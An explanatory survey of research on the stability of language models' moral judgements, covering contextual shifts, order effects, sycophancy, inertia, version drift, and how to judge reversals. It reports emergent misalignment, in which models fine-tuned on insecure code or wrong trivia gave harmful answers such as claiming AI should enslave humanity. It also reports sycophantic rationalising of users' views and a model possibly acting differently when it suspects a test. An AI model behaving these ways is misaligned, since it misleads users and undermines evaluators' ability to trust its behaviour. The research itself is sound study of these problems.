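Sauter and Schirmer tested how models respond when the circumstances of a dilemma change. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, contains 302 ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues' survey, chosen because exactly one of the two actions breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each scenario, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

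In one scenario, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist variation adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional variation adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams. The relational variation replaces the hostages with "your family". All three variations keep the same two choices, killing the leader or refusing to.

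The contextual preference shift is the change in the marginal action likelihood of the rule-breaking action, the average share of replies that choose it. For scenario $x$, variation $v$ and rule-breaking action $a^\star$,

$$\text{CPS}^{(v)}(x) = p(a^\star \mid \mathcal{Z}(v(x))) - p(a^\star \mid \mathcal{Z}(x)).$$

Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 12 of 60 replies to the original scenario and in 21 of 60 when the hostages are the user's family. The shift is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. The model still refuses in most replies, so its majority verdict is unchanged. If the replies are independent, the standard error of this shift is about 0.08, so a single scenario gives only weak evidence. Each variation has between 138 and 269 scenarios, and averages over them are much more precise.

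Across the 22 models, most average shifts were between 5 and 15 points, and almost all were towards breaking the rule. Models that rarely broke rules in the original scenarios shifted about as much as the others. GPT-5.1 shifted less than most, by about 4 to 5 points, and switching on its reasoning made little difference.

Some of the changes in judgement look sensible, because a model that weighs reasons should set aside a minor rule more readily than a grave one. When the person in need became a relative or friend, models' judgements shifted by an average of 4 points if the rule forbade killing and 16 points if it forbade depriving someone of pleasure.

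### Which shifts are mistakes

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. Each participant saw only one version of each scenario, so nobody could compare the original with its variations. The table gives the average shifts in percentage points.

| | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (20 scenarios) | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| 15 open models (108 scenarios) | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
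| 7 closed models (108 scenarios) | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

Relationships affected people's judgements most, but consequences had the largest effect on most models. The order for people is uncertain because the 95 per cent intervals overlap, at 5 to 19 points for relationships and 4 to 13 for consequences. The survey told participants to follow their gut feeling, which Sauter and Schirmer suggest may have weakened the effect of consequences. Most participants were young and European.

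Even a precise measurement of how far people's judgements shift would not establish how far they should shift. Many people think a parent may break some rules for their own child but not for a stranger. On an impartial view, the hostages' lives matter equally whoever they are, so the whole relational shift is an error, in people and models alike. Someone who believes in special duties to family may think the models' judgements shifted too little. How far a judgement should shift also depends on the setting. A hospital would probably want a model to ignore the nurse's friendship with the careless colleague, although friendship is a good reason to help someone move house.

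The emotional variation is easier to criticize. The hostages' screams make the story more vivid but add hardly any information, because anyone would expect kidnapped hostages to be terrified. The consequentialist variation repeats something the story already implies, that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths, and adds that it could also prevent further crimes. A model that had properly considered the original case should respond only to the new fact about further crimes.

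A few results look like errors on almost any view. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, adding that someone had suffered "sleepless nights and anxiety" took some GPT and Claude models from never choosing the ban to always choosing it. Models also sometimes changed their judgements too little. When a scenario included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, the variations hardly affected the models' judgements, though they changed people's a great deal.

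The averages are hard to interpret because every variation favours breaking the rule and none adds an irrelevant detail for comparison, a limitation that Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge. Any added sentence that emphasizes one side might therefore cause some of the shift. This is least likely for the relational variation, which swaps a few words and barely changes the length, whereas the other two add at least ten words.

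Developers may be able to adjust these sensitivities. Sauter and Schirmer strengthened or weakened each kind of shift in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by altering its internal activity, which lowered its scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 points. A developer using this method would still have to decide how much a relationship or a scream should count.

### Conversations with both controls

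In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) added both relevant and irrelevant remarks and tested models in conversation. Most of the researchers, including Haas, work at Google DeepMind. They took 200 dilemmas from *MoReBench* (2025), half of them everyday problems and half higher-risk situations that an AI agent might face. Each dilemma has one reason for an action and one against it.

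A script supplied the user's side. The user describes the dilemma, gives both reasons and eventually asks, "So what do I do?" The model replies freely at every turn. The researchers varied four things:

- whether the reason for or the reason against came first
- whether the reasons came in one message or two
- whether the user favoured the action, opposed it or stated no view
- whether the user later added a relevant remark, an irrelevant remark or nothing, with each kind of remark also tried in capital letters

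These choices give 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 conversations per dilemma, or 12,000 per model. With four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro), the total is 48,000 conversations.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each reply from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it), with 0 for balanced advice. In a sample, its ratings exactly matched the human ones 86 per cent of the time, while two human raters matched each other 94 per cent.

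The irrelevant remarks were cheerful small talk, such as a comment on the lovely weather. They had almost no average effect, with the largest change for any model being 0.027 points on the two-point scale. This was an easy test because the weather is obviously irrelevant. A detail that merely looks relevant, such as the careless colleague's nationality, would be harder to ignore. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average, so the result rules out a general shift in one direction but not occasional reversals.

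Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the relevant remarks, which added a constraint that counted against the tested model's latest advice. In one conversation, a tourist is deciding whether to expose a resort that exploits local people. The new constraint is that the tourist leaves in two hours and armed guards search every departing guest's devices. Capital letters made no difference, but in the everyday dilemmas the relevant remarks moved the models' final ratings by up to 0.66 points on average, though Claude's moved by at most 0.4.

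The models passed both controls on the everyday cases, but in the printed examples the relevant messages usually argue for a conclusion as well as giving new facts. The tourist, for instance, asks whether dropping the whole idea is "the only rational choice". If a model then changes its advice, we cannot tell from the experiment whether it was responding to the guards or to the pressure. A message that only described the guards would be a better control.

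The messages also pointed out what mattered, so the model had less to work out for itself. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticizes moral tests for relying too heavily on ready-made scenarios that highlight the moral features. A nurse may mention the missed insulin halfway through a long complaint about the rota, without suggesting that it bears on her question. A model that responds well to an explicit argument could still overlook that detail.

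### Firmness or rigidity

In the AI-risk dilemmas, Claude still responded to new reasons against acting, but new reasons in favour raised its rating by only 0.15 points on average, and it kept advising against the action. Tennant and colleagues found the same pattern when the new message introduced another person with a stake in the decision instead of a practical constraint.

Claude may simply have required a stronger justification for drastic action by an AI system than for holding back, in which case its firmness is a virtue. Suppose that acting wrongly would be nine times as bad as wrongly failing to act. An agent should then act only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that acting is right. A strong new reason might raise its confidence from 40 to 70 per cent, but the right advice would still be to hold back. A user can also invent an emergency to get an agent to do something dangerous,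 and the agent often has no way to check whether the emergency is real.

The same result could also come from rigidity. Tennant and colleagues consider a model too rigid if it ignores relevant new information. An AI agent that no reason can sway is also dangerous, for example if it controls a ward's drug cabinet and a patient will die without an unauthorized dose. Average ratings cannot show whether Claude is firm or rigid. A better test would gradually strengthen the reasons for acting to see whether Claude eventually gives way, as a firm model would but a rigid one would not.

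The comparison with other models is also imperfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote separate counterarguments for each model, so Claude may have faced weaker ones than the other models did. The same Gemini model also rated the replies.

Claude's replies to the tourist, in one of the everyday cases, show that a small change of position can be appropriate. Claude accepted that the guards were a serious danger and advised the tourist to leave quietly, memorize the details and contact journalists and other organizations from home. The danger justified delaying the report but not abandoning it. Claude also remarked that each of the tourist's messages had made the obstacles greater in a way that justified doing nothing. Tennant and colleagues suggest that Claude may have suspected a test. If so, a model could be firmer in experiments than with real users.

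### The order of the reasons

Changing the order of the reasons or the number of messages had much larger effects than small talk. Reversing the order of the two reasons changed whether a model recommended the action in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, and splitting them over two messages instead of giving both in one did so in 10 to 24 per cent. The researchers ran each conversation only once, at temperature zero. Some chance variation remains at that setting, so these rates include an unknown amount of noise.

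However, these changes consistently favoured one side, which would not happen by chance. The table converts the paper's statistical estimates into odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 1.5 means the odds of a more favourable rating were one and a half times as high.

| Model | Reason for acting comes last, both in one message | Reason for acting comes last, in separate messages | User favours acting instead of opposing it |
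|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.02 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.77 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.04 | 1.64 | 1.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.02 |

None of the differences in the one-message column is statistically significant. When the reasons came in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the last one. Claude hardly reacted to the user's opinion but was nearly as susceptible to order as the others, so its resistance to sycophancy did not extend to this other irrelevant influence.

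By the end of both conversations the model has the same two reasons, and their moral weight does not depend on which message they came in. Timing may occasionally carry information, though. If the model advises the nurse to let the error go and she replies that the ward has had several like it, she may be signalling that this matters most to her. A user who wants more stable advice could put all the considerations in a single message, where their order made little difference.

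### Moral deliberative sycophancy

To test sycophancy, the researchers scripted the model's first reply as a question about what the user thought. The user then stated a view without giving a reason. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards that view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points (2 to 6.5 per cent of the scale's two-point range). In some dilemmas the shift reached 1.5 points, enough to turn firm advice against an action into firm advice for it. Claude showed no significant shift.

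The average effect is small compared with the 0.66 points that a new constraint could produce, and some deference to users is reasonable. If someone asks whether to leave a steady job to paint, the answer depends partly on what they want. The nurse's wish to avoid an awkward report has much less bearing on what she owes her patients.

Most research on sycophancy checks whether a model changes its verdict to please the user. Tennant and colleagues use the term *moral deliberative sycophancy* when the model adjusts its justification as well. In one dilemma, a user with a small budget is deciding whether to buy sweatshop-made supplies for a charity event. After the user leaned towards buying them, Gemini 3.1 Pro explained why that choice made sense on utilitarian grounds, then gave the opposing view. It finally advised buying the supplies, and its reasons included the user's own feeling that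 this was practical.

Someone who read only that conversation might find the argument reasonable. They would see the fault only if they also saw the same model argue just as readily against the purchase for a user who leaned the other way. Under Stenseke and colleagues' account, a reason could therefore excuse an inconsistency even if the model produced it to fit the user.

The evidence is weaker for justifications than for verdicts. The researchers used a language model to flag replies that seemed to rationalize the user's view. It flagged more replies when the user had stated a view, especially in the next reply, and more from the models whose verdicts moved most. But it also flagged some when the user had stated no view, so part of what it detected was a general habit of reassurance. The paper describes a human check of the numerical ratings but not of these flags.

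### Evidence of inertia

Other research suggests that models' answers can be hard to change. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2026) asked each of seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to answer two questionnaires about values as 200 different people, with randomly chosen ages, religions, occupations, countries and other traits. On average, about 60 per cent of a model's answers to a question were still the same, out of six options.

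Lee and colleagues measure this concentration with an inertia index. For moral dimension $d$,

$$I(d) = 1 - \frac{H(p_d)}{\log_2 6},$$

where $H(p_d)$ is the entropy of the answers in bits. The index is 1 if every persona gives the same answer, 0 if the answers spread evenly over all six options, and about 0.61 if they split evenly between two. The averages were 0.50 for fairness and 0.46 for avoiding harm, but only 0.17 to 0.20 for loyalty, authority and purity. The personas did affect some answers considerably. In a subset of models, the average score for valuing tradition rose from 2.5 for non-religious personas to 4.3 for Orthodox ones.

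Inertia is not necessarily a fault. Real people of every age and religion might largely agree, for example, with the questionnaire item stating that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. The study does not compare the personas' answers with those of the people they represent, so it cannot show how much the answers should have varied. Lee and colleagues think developers plausibly intended the steadiness about harm and fairness. They worry more about loyalty, authority and tradition, where a model that answers similarly for every persona may misrepresent people from different cultures.

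These results are largely compatible with the shifts in the other experiments. A persona's age or occupation is no reason to accept cruelty to animals, whereas a new danger to hostages may be a reason to act. A model that ignored the persona and responded to the danger would meet the double requirement. The questionnaires also mostly cover general principles, on which models have firm views, while the dilemmas are closely balanced. As Huang's curve implies, the same influence moves a firm judgement much less than a balanced one.

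Averages can also stay steady while individual verdicts change. If 11 verdicts in 100 flip from yes to no and another 11 flip from no to yes, the average stays the same, although 22 per cent of the verdicts have changed. A model may therefore be stable on average and still give unreliable advice on a particular case.

The age of the models cannot explain all of the difference, because the inertia study and Sauter and Schirmer's experiment both included Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. In the latter, every model moved on average towards breaking the rule. The inertia study included none of the four models that Tennant and colleagues tested, and it used only single questions, so it provides no evidence on whether the inertia would hold over several messages, where the order effects appeared. Testing this would require giving the same current models the same dilemmas while varying the persona,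 the facts, the user's opinion and the order of the reasons one at a time.

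## Changes over time

A nurse who asks about the missed multivitamin in March, and again in September in the same words, may get opposite advice. The model may have changed between the two dates. If it hasn't, the difference may come from chance, from changes the provider (the company that runs the model and sells access to it) made to the surrounding software, or from the assistant remembering something the nurse told it in June. In the table below, the model counts as changed only if its weights have changed.

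| Cause of the different answer | Has the model itself changed? | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | No | Repeats on a single day disagree as often as repeats months apart |
| A change in how the provider serves fixed weights | No | Answers, refusals or the amount of reasoning shift under a name that the provider describes as fixed |
| Replacement behind one model name | Yes | Answers shift, sometimes with a notice or a new version label in the response |
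| A new release | Yes | A new name, usually with an announcement |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Often nothing but the shift in answers, unless the company discloses the training |
| Memory or a long conversation | No | The difference disappears in a fresh conversation with memory off |

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the same model behind a name but changes how it delivers the model, for instance with new safety filters or default settings. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or withdraws the model. A change in delivery can look exactly like a replacement to someone who sees only the answers.

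### Separating drift from chance

The best-known early comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024). They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. They did not set out to measure moral verdicts, but, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, they reported how often the same version disagreed with itself on a repeated question. The rates were 2.8 and 7.0 per cent. Later studies often omit this check.

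These rates are noise floors, so a 7 per cent difference between March and June would be evidence of drift in a model with the lower rate but not in one with the higher rate.

Counting mismatched answers is a blunt way to look for drift, however. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the model recommends reporting on the first date and $p_2$ the probability on the second. The expected disagreement between the dates exceeds the average disagreement within each date by

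$$p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1) - \big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big] = (p_1 - p_2)^2.$$

If the probability of a "report" answer falls from 75 to 55 per cent, the model tells 20 fewer nurses in every hundred that they should report. Yet the disagreement rate rises only from 43.5 to 47.5 per cent, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. Asking many times on each date and comparing the shares of "report" answers would show the drop much more clearly.

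### Fixed weights, different answers

Huang found a clear case of drift while testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 on moral dilemmas, although Anthropic says in its documentation that this name refers to a fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration it does not update. Anthropic also says that the serving layer (the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and samples tokens) may change, but it describes the resulting differences as minor.

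Huang compared 768 matched trials from June and August. With reasoning off, the effect of the options' printed order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. The measured bias towards "no" was −0.273 in both months. A tester who tracked only this bias would have missed the change.

At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59 per cent of the June trials but in none of the August trials. It also began to refuse two veterinary dilemmas, though only at some reasoning settings. With reasoning off or low, it refused at least 471 of 480 rating questions about these dilemmas, but with a fixed reasoning budget it refused none.

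The size of the drop in the order effect is uncertain because it was measured on only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons gave similar reductions of 41 to 48 per cent. Huang found no notice of the changes and could not tell which part of the serving layer had caused them. Anthropic says the weights stayed the same, but no outsider can inspect them to check.

Both pulls concern the answer format, not the model's stance, but a change in either can still change a verdict. Suppose the model leans slightly towards reporting, with a stance of 0.13, and an app always prints the options in the order that works against reporting. With an order pull of 0.176, the probability of "report" is (1 + 0.13 − 0.176) / 2, or 48 per cent. With a pull of 0.091, it is 52 per cent. The app's most common verdict would change between June and August even though the model's stance stayed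 the same.

### Another model behind the same name

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger swing. The researchers had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They used 14 opening prompts to test two ChatGPT models, each on the website and through the programming interface, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They scored ChatGPT's replies for positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and negative behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They then compared their October 2025 results with mid-August results from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark that used the same opening prompts.

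In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Two different teams ran the tests, but a difference in procedure is less likely to explain the reversal because ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates.

Both tests of ChatGPT-5 used a model name ending in "latest". Kaplan notes that the provider can switch such a name to an updated model, so a replacement is the most likely cause of the change in scores, though the scores don't prove it. The study measured sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions, not moral verdicts. Its results still matter to anyone tracking verdicts, because a model that becomes less sycophantic may also stop giving the nurse the verdict she hopes for.

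Providers sometimes announce that they are replacing a model. Facchini records that from 8 October 2026, requests for Google's gemini-3.7-flash went to gemini-3.8-flash. A hospital app that requested the older model by name would have started giving the newer model's advice without anyone at the hospital changing the code.

An outsider can test for an unannounced model substitution by asking about obscure facts. *KBF* (2026) uses questions such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The tester stores the genuine model's answers, measures how often the model fails to repeat them, then puts the same questions to the suspect service. Suppose the genuine model misses 5 per cent of its stored answers and the service misses 20 out of 100. The genuine model would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing that many. A match would be weaker evidence that moral verdicts are unchanged,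 because a change to a safety filter could alter moral answers without affecting answers about boiling points.

### New releases

A new release is the easiest change to notice, but people go on quoting the old model's test results, even though few would expect the new model to agree with the old one on everything. *The Moving Target* audits three successive generations in each of four open release lines, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. It covers five trust-related benchmarks with three prompt templates each, totalling 180 evaluations and 36,000 decisions on individual items.

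The audit's main figure is the average size of the change from one generation to the next, ignoring direction. Increases and decreases don't cancel out in this average, so chance differences would put it above zero even if nothing had changed. The researchers estimated how large it would be by chance, and the observed average was well above that. The benchmarks cover matters such as truthfulness, stereotypes and toxic language, but not verdicts on moral scenarios. The models are open, so anyone can download an old generation and test it again, which is impossible once a provider withdraws a closed model.

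A bias can also persist in a successor model but take a different form. Facchini asked models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave graduates of elite universities about 30,400 euros more than other founders. Its 2026 successor gave them only about 9,400 euros more, but its funding rate for elite graduates was 33 percentage points higher than for other founders, up from 7. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

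Two studies examine morality across successive model releases. Naser (2026), according to Kaplan, traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) compared dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023 to April 2024, along with newer models. It tested most of them on 50,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car must harm one group of people or another. With dated versions, researchers can attribute a change to a particular update. Neither design can show whether the change was intended, since developers may deliberately revise how a model handles moral questions.

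### How narrow fine-tuning changes moral answers

Businesses often fine-tune a model for one job, such as customer service or medical triage, and sell the result under their own product name. Users may never learn that the model was fine-tuned. This matters because the effects of fine-tuning can extend well beyond that job.

Betley and colleagues, whose work Kaplan summarizes, fine-tuned a model to write computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, asserting for instance that AI should enslave humanity, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When the training prompts said the same code was for educational purposes, the effect was small. The model therefore probably generalized from the apparent willingness to harm a user who had not asked for flawed code, rather than from the code itself.

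A model uses the same weights for code and for moral advice, which makes such a spread possible. The model may more easily become slightly more willing to harm people in general than learn to do harm only when writing code. That general change would also affect its advice about a colleague's mistake. Researchers have not agreed on an explanation. Kaplan favours the view that the fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training instead of teaching the model something new.

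The effect also varies greatly between models. In another experiment that Kaplan cites, Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and got misaligned answers 0.68 per cent of the time, compared with 0.07 per cent without the fine-tuning. That is nearly a tenfold increase, but a tester who asked only a hundred questions could easily miss it.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) measured the moral attitudes of three sizes of GPT-4.1 before and after fine-tuning them on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to reverse the effects by training the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models rated 36 statements from a moral foundations questionnaire ten times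 each and replied to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

Questionnaire scores in the table range from −0.5 (the moral orientation that dominated the original model's description of itself) to 0.5 (the opposite orientation). Harmfulness scores range from 0 to 1 and count only the worst of ten replies to each prompt. All figures are averages over the three sizes.

| Measure | Original models | After the bad examples | After the corrected examples |
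|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, trivia training | −0.17 | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| Questionnaire, code training | −0.17 | −0.29 | −0.12 |
| Harmfulness, trivia training | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Harmfulness, code training | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Eight hundred wrong trivia answers, none about morality, pushed the average questionnaire score past the midpoint. The shift was especially large for care and harm, but scores for equality and purity did not cross the midpoint. Insecure code also made the models more harmful, but it moved their questionnaire scores further towards the original orientation, so a tester who relied on the questionnaire would have seen no cause for alarm.

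The corrected trivia examples produced a similar mismatch. They moved the questionnaire score back past its starting point, but harmfulness remained about six times its original level. Harmfulness stayed high mainly in the two smaller models, while in the largest it fell back to 0.18. The questionnaire asks how well general statements describe the model's opinions, so it measures moral attitudes rather than verdicts on scenarios. Vaugrante and colleagues consider some of its items ambiguous. Since they trained no model on correct trivia alone, part of the shift could come from fine-tuning of any kind.

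Test settings can also hide these effects. In one model that Kaplan fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, most of the change appeared only when the model answered without reasoning first.

### Memory, long conversations and hidden text

An assistant with memory may give the nurse different advice in September because she complained about the same colleague in July. The weights are the same, but the model now has more text to respond to, some of which may be morally relevant. She can check whether memory caused the change by asking again in a temporary chat. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats when they tested the ChatGPT website, so that one conversation could not affect the next.

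A model may also drift within one long conversation, but small samples can falsely suggest such drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures changes in a model's persona over long coding sessions. In a check with five scored sets of answers per model, two scoring models disagreed about which way Claude Haiku 4.5 had moved. The disagreement disappeared when the researchers repeated each question 25 times. They attributed the earlier disagreement to the small sample and to cut-off replies from one scorer.

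Testers can introduce extra text without noticing. Huang intercepted the messages that command-line developer tools send to models and found that Claude's tool, by default, adds 17,766 characters of software-engineering instructions to each question. Gemini 3 Flash's stances on the dilemmas, when collected through a command-line tool, differed from those collected directly by an average of 0.335 on a scale from −1 to 1. Huang attributes the gap to the tool's added text, though the two sets were also collected at different times.

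Results can differ just as much between a company's website and its programming interface. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much negative behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the programming interface as on the website. Someone who tested the website in March and the interface in September could mistake this difference for drift.

### How steady moral answers have been

Current models can give very steady moral answers over a few weeks. Huang gave three models the same prompts on two occasions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answers 97.5 per cent of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8 per cent of the time after two weeks. Their average stance changed by no more than 0.007.

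After three to fourteen days, GPT-5.6-Luna matched its earlier answers only 85.6 per cent of the time, but its average stance moved by just 0.001. Sampling would produce this pattern in an unchanged model, but so could shifts on particular dilemmas that cancel each other out.

Similar evidence exists for the reasons that models give. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) repeated a set of moral vignettes with six models and analysed how the models explained their judgements. The models' moral profiles were stable, with a few exceptions. However, stable explanations do not guarantee stable verdicts, because a model can cite concern for patients both when it recommends reporting a colleague and when it recommends speaking to the colleague privately.

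### When an audit result expires

Even a sound test describes only what a model name returned on the day of the test. Facchini defines the *temporal validity* of an audit result as the period during which it still accurately describes what the name returns. That period ends when the provider changes the model or how it is delivered, and the change may not be apparent from the result or the model's replies.

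Facchini gave a dated version of GPT-4.1 the same 216 founder profiles, 25 times each, in September 2025 and September 2026. The model's preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A repeat five weeks later gave 0.38, so the drop was large compared with the short-term variation. The nine effects in the audit differed significantly between the two years when tested together, but no single effect did under the strictest test. The outputs cannot show whether the change was version drift or product drift, and they concern investment decisions, not moral verdicts.

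The direction of the bias was much more stable over time than its size. All 16 runs, across five providers, favoured founders from elite universities. Broad findings about moral verdicts may likewise stay accurate longer than precise ones. A small drift will hardly change the answers of a model that firmly recommends reporting fatal errors, but a finding that a model recommends reporting a missed multivitamin 55 per cent of the time could be out of date within weeks.

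A fixed expiry date would not solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, more than GPT-4.1's had changed in a year. However, one repeat is not enough to tell how much the model ordinarily varies between runs. Facchini proposes that any change to the model should trigger a new audit, and that every response should be labelled with the model version that produced it.

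This depends on providers announcing their changes. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice, in documents they can edit at any time, and that they did not meet the promised period in either of the two cases that could be checked. Huang detected changes to Claude Sonnet 4.6 but found no notice of them, so an audit triggered only by announcements would have missed them. Facchini therefore also advises organizations to keep checking the models they use.

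## When a reversal is unexplained

Suppose a hospital asks an assistant the same question many times in March and again in September. In March the assistant nearly always tells nurses to report a missed multivitamin, and in September it nearly always tells them not to. When the hospital complains, the provider says it replaced the model in July. That explains what caused the change, but it gives nurses no reason to think the new advice is better.

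### Causes and justifications

The provider has given a causal explanation, an account of what produced the change. A justifying explanation is a reason the verdicts should differ, such as "the second patient was harmed". Every reversal has a cause, so if having a cause were enough, no reversal would count as unexplained. A reversal is unexplained when it lacks a justifying explanation, even if its cause is well understood.

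The same distinction applies to people. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, imagines a friend who gives $50 to a charity because he believes he has a moral duty to donate. A week later he turns another collector away and says he has no such duty. Bad sleep might explain the change, but it would not justify it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) note in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that tastes are different, because nobody criticizes a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next.

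Three things can justify a reversal. The first is a morally relevant difference between the cases, such as the September patient depending on the vitamin after stomach surgery. The second is new information, such as a study showing that small omissions on a ward usually precede serious ones. The third is an openly stated change of principle, as when a developer announces that its model will now recommend a report only if an error could have harmed someone.

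If the question is the same word for word, a difference between the cases usually can't explain the reversal, which leaves new information or a new principle. New information can explain it only if it reached the model, through training, a web search or the question itself. A hospital rule introduced in June might make the September advice correct, but it cannot have been the reason for the advice if the model had no access to it. A change of principle has to be stated openly, because anyone can invent a principle afterwards to fit verdicts that have already changed. A principle announced in advance predicts verdicts on cases nobody has asked about yet, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong.

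### The generality test

Under the generality test, a reason offered for one verdict must also govern the model's verdicts on other cases where it applies.

Suppose the September model's explanation for its new advice is that nurses need not report an error that did no harm. The missed multivitamin did no harm in March either, so the explanation can only be a change of principle, which implies that the March advice was too strict. A tester then gives the model four cases, repeating each often enough to rule out chance.

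| Case | What the principle implies | The model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A missed multivitamin, no harm | No need to report | Let it go |
| A missed dose of insulin, and the patient falls ill | Nothing, because there was harm | Report |
| A double dose of insulin that luckily does no harm | No need to report | Report |
| A missed vitamin D tablet, no harm | No need to report | Report |

The first two verdicts fit the principle. The third does not, but the model could narrow the principle to errors that did no harm and were never likely to do any. The added condition reflects a real moral difference, because a double dose of insulin is dangerous even if the patient is unharmed.

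The fourth verdict shows that the reason is ad hoc. Missing the vitamin D tablet was as harmless as missing the multivitamin, and no riskier. The principle can be kept only by adding an exception for vitamin D, and the only support for that exception is that it fits the answers. Anyone free to add exceptions can fit a principle to any list of verdicts, so a tester should also try a narrowed principle on new cases.

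Courts in common-law countries do something similar when they distinguish a precedent. A court may decline to follow an otherwise binding decision by pointing to a difference in the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives an example about trusts. One court rules that a person who received trust property without paying for it, in breach of the trust, must give it back. A later court lets another recipient keep such property because she had relied on it, say by using it as security for a loan.

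The later ruling must keep all the conditions of the earlier one, add its own, and still support the earlier result. The narrowed principle about insulin meets these formal requirements, but so does the arbitrary exception for vitamin D, so they cannot replace a judgement about which differences matter.

Some courts can also overrule a precedent. To do so, they must at least think it was wrongly decided, and often that it was plainly wrong. Similarly, a model that changes its principle should admit that its old advice was mistaken. An unexplained reversal is like a court ruling the opposite way without mentioning the earlier case.

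The comparison with courts is limited, because courts must often follow precedents they disagree with. A person is normally free to reconsider a decision unless someone else has relied on it, and a model's March verdict has no more authority than a person's. A nurse who reported a colleague on the model's advice can reasonably ask why the advice has changed, but it would be unreasonable to ask the model to repeat a mistake.

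### Noticing an inconsistency

A person can have good reason to reverse a verdict even when no fact about the case has changed. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe this in "Moral Reasoning on the Ground" (2012), and Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, explains their account with an example from occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, collapses at a family's door. The mother reluctantly decides to hand him over, because the Nazis will murder her family if they discover him. Her son Marius asks what she would want another family to do if he were in the same position in Oslo. The thought of that family giving him up repels her. She can find no morally relevant difference between the two young men, and the family decides to help Jan.

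On Campbell and Kumar's account, a person reacts differently to two cases and then notices that the cases seem alike. If no relevant difference comes to mind, the conflict feels uncomfortable and the person wants to resolve it. They can revise the less tenable reaction, or they can propose a new difference and test it on another case, which starts the process again.

Paulo illustrates the second way with Peter Singer's argument that people who would ruin a suit to save a drowning child should also give up luxuries to feed a starving child abroad. A critic may reply that the drowning child has only one possible rescuer. Singer then adds idle bystanders to the story and argues that they do not reduce anyone's duty to help.

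The mother's reversal is justified because her two verdicts were inconsistent and she was surer of the one about Marius. The inconsistency alone did not settle which verdict to give up, because she could have answered that the family in Oslo would have to surrender Marius too.

Paulo objects that the account resolves one conflict without producing a rule for later cases. The remedy is to state a tentative rule, apply it to new cases, and narrow it where necessary, as courts do. A reversal made this way amounts to an openly adopted change of principle, and the generality test applies to it. The mother who decided to shelter Jan should also shelter the next fugitive in the same danger.

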